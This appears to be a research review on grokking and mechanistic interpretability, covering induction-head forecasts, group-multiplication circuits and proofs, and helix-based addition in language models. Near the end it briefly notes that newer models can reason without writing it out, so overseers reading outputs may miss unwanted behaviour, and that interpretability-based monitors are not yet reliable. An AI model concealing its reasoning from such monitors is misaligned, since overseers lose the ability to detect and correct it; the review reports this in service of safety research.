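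Howe then predicted that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested this fixed window on new runs. The prediction was right for all 10 wider networks and for 9 of 10 networks trained on a different language. Always predicting the middle of the original range would have been off by up to 875 steps, so the alarm added information about individual runs.

The fixed interval failed when Howe changed the learning rate. Halving it made the gap between the two heads 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came after a median of 84% of the time needed to learn copying, so Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one. The new rule's forecasts were correct in all five networks trained at a learning rate Howe hadn't used before.

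When Howe removed all repetition from the data in the first artificial language, the early head raised no false alarms, because the head then served no purpose. So, to try to make the rule fail, Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous symbol is useful even when there is nothing to copy. The early head formed in every network, including 10 that couldn't learn to copy, and the rule raised a false alarm in all 10. Howe removed these false alarms by requiring an early improvement in copying behaviour at the same time, and the stricter rule still gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice in the successful runs.

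The better rule raised no false alarms in 33 runs, counting all the blocked language models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

### Whether knowing the mechanism improves forecasts

The clearest evidence comes from the language-model experiments, where knowing that one head depends on another gave Howe about 20 times as much notice as the training loss did. The trap language shows the limit of this approach. The early head is necessary for copying but not sufficient, so it is a good warning only where the head has no other use.

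For modular addition, the comparison is much less direct. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) cites work by Achyuthan Sivasankar on a measure of how well a network's Fourier components are synchronised. The measure reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before generalisation, or about 1,700 on average. That average is longer than the 1,117 steps for Xu's defect or the 950 for ILDR, but the three figures come from different networks, operations and definitions of the event, so the difference may have nothing to do with knowledge of the Fourier components.

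How far a measure leads or lags generalisation can also depend on the network's architecture. Truong found that in a transformer without layer normalisation, 87% of the fall in the embedding's rank had occurred by the time the network generalised. Adding layer normalisation, with no other change, reduced this to 25%.

Knowledge of the mechanism seems most useful for deciding when not to trust an alarm. In the digit experiments, knowing which weight norms allow generalisation made it possible to use a measure that was otherwise prone to false alarms. In the trap language, knowing that the early head could have another use explained why behaviour had to be checked. The blocked arithmetic networks need a similar check, since finding the expected structure in them wasn't enough to tell whether they would generalise. Nanda and colleagues suggest deleting each of the 56 frequencies in turn, which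 would be natural to test on such networks alongside the defect, ILDR and the plain loss on unseen pairs.

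## Evidence from other tasks and from language models

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. One element leaves the others unchanged, as 0 does in addition, and every element has a partner that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Power and colleagues included the table of these combinations in the first grokking experiments. This task tests the circular accounts harder than a new modulus does, because there is no obvious way to place rearrangements on a circle. Order also matters, since swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order.

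### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a general version of the clock. Turning a point round a circle amounts to multiplying its coordinates by a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying the matrices for two angles gives the matrix for their sum. Every group has sets of matrices that work like this, with a matrix ρ(a) for each element a such that

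ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab),

where ab is the combination of a and b. In their account, the embedding stores ρ(a) and ρ(b), the neurons multiply them, and the output weights score each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest for the identity matrix, which is what this product gives when c is the right answer. For addition modulo p, the trace is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score, and each frequency has its own set of matrices.

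They tested this on a network with 128 ReLU neurons that had learned to combine rearrangements. The network used two sets of matrices, one made up of the single numbers 1 and −1, which show whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, and the other of 4 × 4 matrices. The traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using them in place of the logits cut the loss by 70%. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the 4 × 4 matrix of ab raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of a uniform guess.

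Chughtai and colleagues also adapted restricted and excluded loss to this network and found the same three overlapping stages as in modular addition. The measures therefore work on a second task, once the matrices are known. However, the team did not show how ReLU neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices. The first analysis of modular addition had left the same gap.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design and found no evidence that the neurons multiply the 4 × 4 matrices. For nearly every neuron, the input from a and the input from b each took only a few distinct values. Each value belonged to one coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

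One of their examples shows how such a neuron works. Suppose the network has to apply b and then a, and the neuron checks whether the combination moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Rearrangement b moves this object to some place j′, and a moves whatever is in some place j to place 1. The combination passes the check only if j and j′ are the same. The neuron adds one value for j and one for j′:

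| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if j is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value if j′ is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero when the places match and nonzero otherwise. ReLU discards negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects those. If either neuron is active, the right answer doesn't move the object from place 5 to place 1, and the output weights lower the scores of the 24 answers that do. There are 25 such checks, one for each combination of a starting place and a final place, and together they identify the right answer.

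The logits can't show which account is correct. The trace for the 4 × 4 matrices equals the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, minus one, so counting those objects ranks the answers in the same order as multiplying matrices, much as the clock and the pizza give similar logits.

Stander and colleagues relied on interventions instead. Reversing the signs of the values from one input cut accuracy to zero, while reversing them for both inputs left it at 100%, as expected from the cancellation in the table. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes each check exact, lowered the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

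### What the proofs decided

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Each 4 × 4 matrix rearranges the same five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space among themselves, with one point for each place. Each neuron's weights depend on where a rearrangement sends one of the points, so they are constant on cosets. They are also weighted sums of matrix entries.

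The explanation had lacked a relation between neurons, which in the example means that all 25 checks must use the same five values for the places. Five of the checks count against any given answer, one for each object. Their sums are all zero for the right answer, while for a wrong answer they add up to zero but aren't all zero, so at least one is positive and lowers that answer's score. The right answer's lead over a wrong one depends only on how the two differ, whatever the inputs were. The clock has the same property, since its score depends only on a + b − c.

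This makes a short proof possible. Wu and colleagues built an idealised copy of each trained network that follows their account exactly. Checking the copy on one pair of inputs is enough, because the right answer's lead is the same for every pair. They then calculated how far the real network's logits could differ from the copy's. Wherever the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must be right. They applied the method to 100 networks:

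| Method | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 14,400 pairs | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Proof based on the unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Proof based on cosets alone | 0% | not given |

The average guarantee is 50.4% because about half the networks have guarantees of nearly 100% and most of the others have guarantees of zero. In 45 networks, the team found that the neurons did not share the same values or that some checks were missing. Those networks also answer correctly, and nobody has fully explained how. The result is still stronger than Yip and colleagues' proof for modular addition, which could not guarantee any network's answers.

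The proofs support the unified account for about half the networks, but they don't refute the coset account. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been too pessimistic about cosets. They have other evidence that the coset account was incomplete. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, the results went in the same direction. Interventions can rule out an explanation if its predictions fail, but results that other explanations also predict are only weak support for it.

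The unified account also explains why the networks studied by Chughtai and colleagues learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first set and at least 100 for the second, because the second set's matrices permute ten points instead of five.

Both earlier teams described their accounts as complete and supported them with ablations. They mistakenly inferred the whole computation from accurate descriptions of its parts. The same mistake is possible with modular addition, where several accounts also fit the neurons and the logits.

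### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text, and they usually have to find the sum itself instead of a remainder. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

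In all three models, the internal vector for a number a was close to a weighted sum of a itself and the waves

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

T is the period, the distance after which a wave repeats. The waves place the number on four circles, and the term a adds a straight line. A circle combined with a line gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The line is necessary to distinguish numbers such as 50 and 150, which have the same position on all four circles.

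To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's internal vector with the fitted helix for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. For comparison, they also inserted the right number's actual vector, and a version of it that kept only the nine directions in which the vectors vary most. The table gives the largest rise at any layer:

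| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Nine directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the actual vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. But on three of the other tasks the nine directions worked better, which suggests the vectors contain useful information that the helix misses.

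The two researchers then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into logits. When the researchers kept about 1% of the neurons and replaced the others with their average activity, the model still got 80% of the prompts right. Replacing the inputs of that 1% with fitted lines and waves preserved about three quarters of this performance.

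Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the clock, but their evidence doesn't distinguish it from the pizza, which also ends with the position of a + b. They couldn't isolate the step that turns the separate helices into the combined one, and only suspect that it uses the angle-addition identities. In GPT-J, unlike in Zhong and colleagues' clock, the attention heads mostly move information and the neurons do most of the combining.

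The interpretability company Goodfire found a closer match to the small networks in Llama 3.1 8B. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) describes a group of neurons in layer 18 that add on several circles in parallel. For 6 + 8, they compute the answer as 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. Different neurons handle different circles, as in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

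The model uses the same neurons for dates. When asked for the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. It seems to reuse its general method for addition, even though a circle with twelve positions would give the month directly. Goodfire showed that changing positions on the circles changes the month the model outputs, but the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to get this effect. They describe their account as compelling but incomplete.

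Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model from Anthropic. They replaced its neurons with a larger set of "features", units that are rarely active and often easier to interpret, and traced how these affect one another. For addition, they found parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. A review of the paper describes a feature that responds when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and supports answers ending in 5.

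The two paths resemble the line and the circle of period 10 in the helix, but the feature for 6 and 9 looks like an entry in a lookup table. The helix and the lookup table could both describe the same computation. In the small networks, a neuron that adds two waves also responds most strongly to one combination of inputs, and a method designed to find rarely active features might split such smooth responses into separate cases, though no one has tested this on Claude. Lindsey and colleagues also caution that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their best examples capture a small fraction of the mechanisms.

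Circles appear in both small networks and language models, but for partly different reasons. Small networks trained with a prime modulus learn different frequencies from one another, while the language models share the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit numbers written in base ten. The language model studies examined models only after training, so they provide no evidence that the circles formed through grokking.

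### Whether grokking merits its own explanation

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that researchers should stop treating grokking as a puzzle to solve for its own sake. It groups grokking with other surprising effects that attract many papers but rarely cause problems for people who train models for practical use. In large-scale training, performance on unseen data usually follows performance on training data closely.

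Grokking occurs mainly on small algorithmic tasks. Researchers have produced it with other kinds of data, but typically by making the starting weights unusually large. As of mid-2025, attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. The effect also looks less dramatic when researchers plot loss instead of accuracy.

This is a good argument against assuming that theories of the delay apply to language models. It is a weaker argument against the work on algorithms, since language models also use circles to add, whether or not they grok. Efforts to explain the delay have also had practical benefits. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite Prieto and colleagues' work on rounding errors in the loss as an example.

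They also think grokking shows more broadly that a sudden jump in performance calls for better progress measures. Some useful qualities, such as robustness to inputs designed to mislead the network, can keep improving after ordinary test performance has levelled off, so a flat test curve is weak evidence that learning has stopped.

They recommend that researchers register predictions in advance and put more effort into reconciling rival explanations. Reconciliation helped in the work on permutations, where comparing two incomplete accounts led to a better one. Howe's registered forecasts, including those about induction heads, show the value of stating predictions before seeing the results.

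### Complete accounts of large models

The studies of small networks aimed to explain everything a network does. Two leading teams have since moved away from that aim for large models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI safe. Neel Nanda and Bilal Chughtai, who worked on the accounts of modular addition and permutations, co-wrote it.

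Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It made this change partly out of urgency, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers who read only what a model writes may miss unwanted behaviour. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

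Some researchers are more optimistic about detailed explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), who works at Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata argues that many researchers misread the early evidence when they concluded that large networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make single neurons nearly impossible to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, reports that neurons in language models are active only some of the time, and that short descriptions can capture what they do and predict when they will be active.

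If this holds up, it would remove a major obstacle to explaining large models. But even for permutations of five objects, working out how the neurons combine was harder than describing them. Two teams correctly described the neurons in networks with about a hundred of them, but did not work out how they combine. A third team did, though in only about half of the networks.
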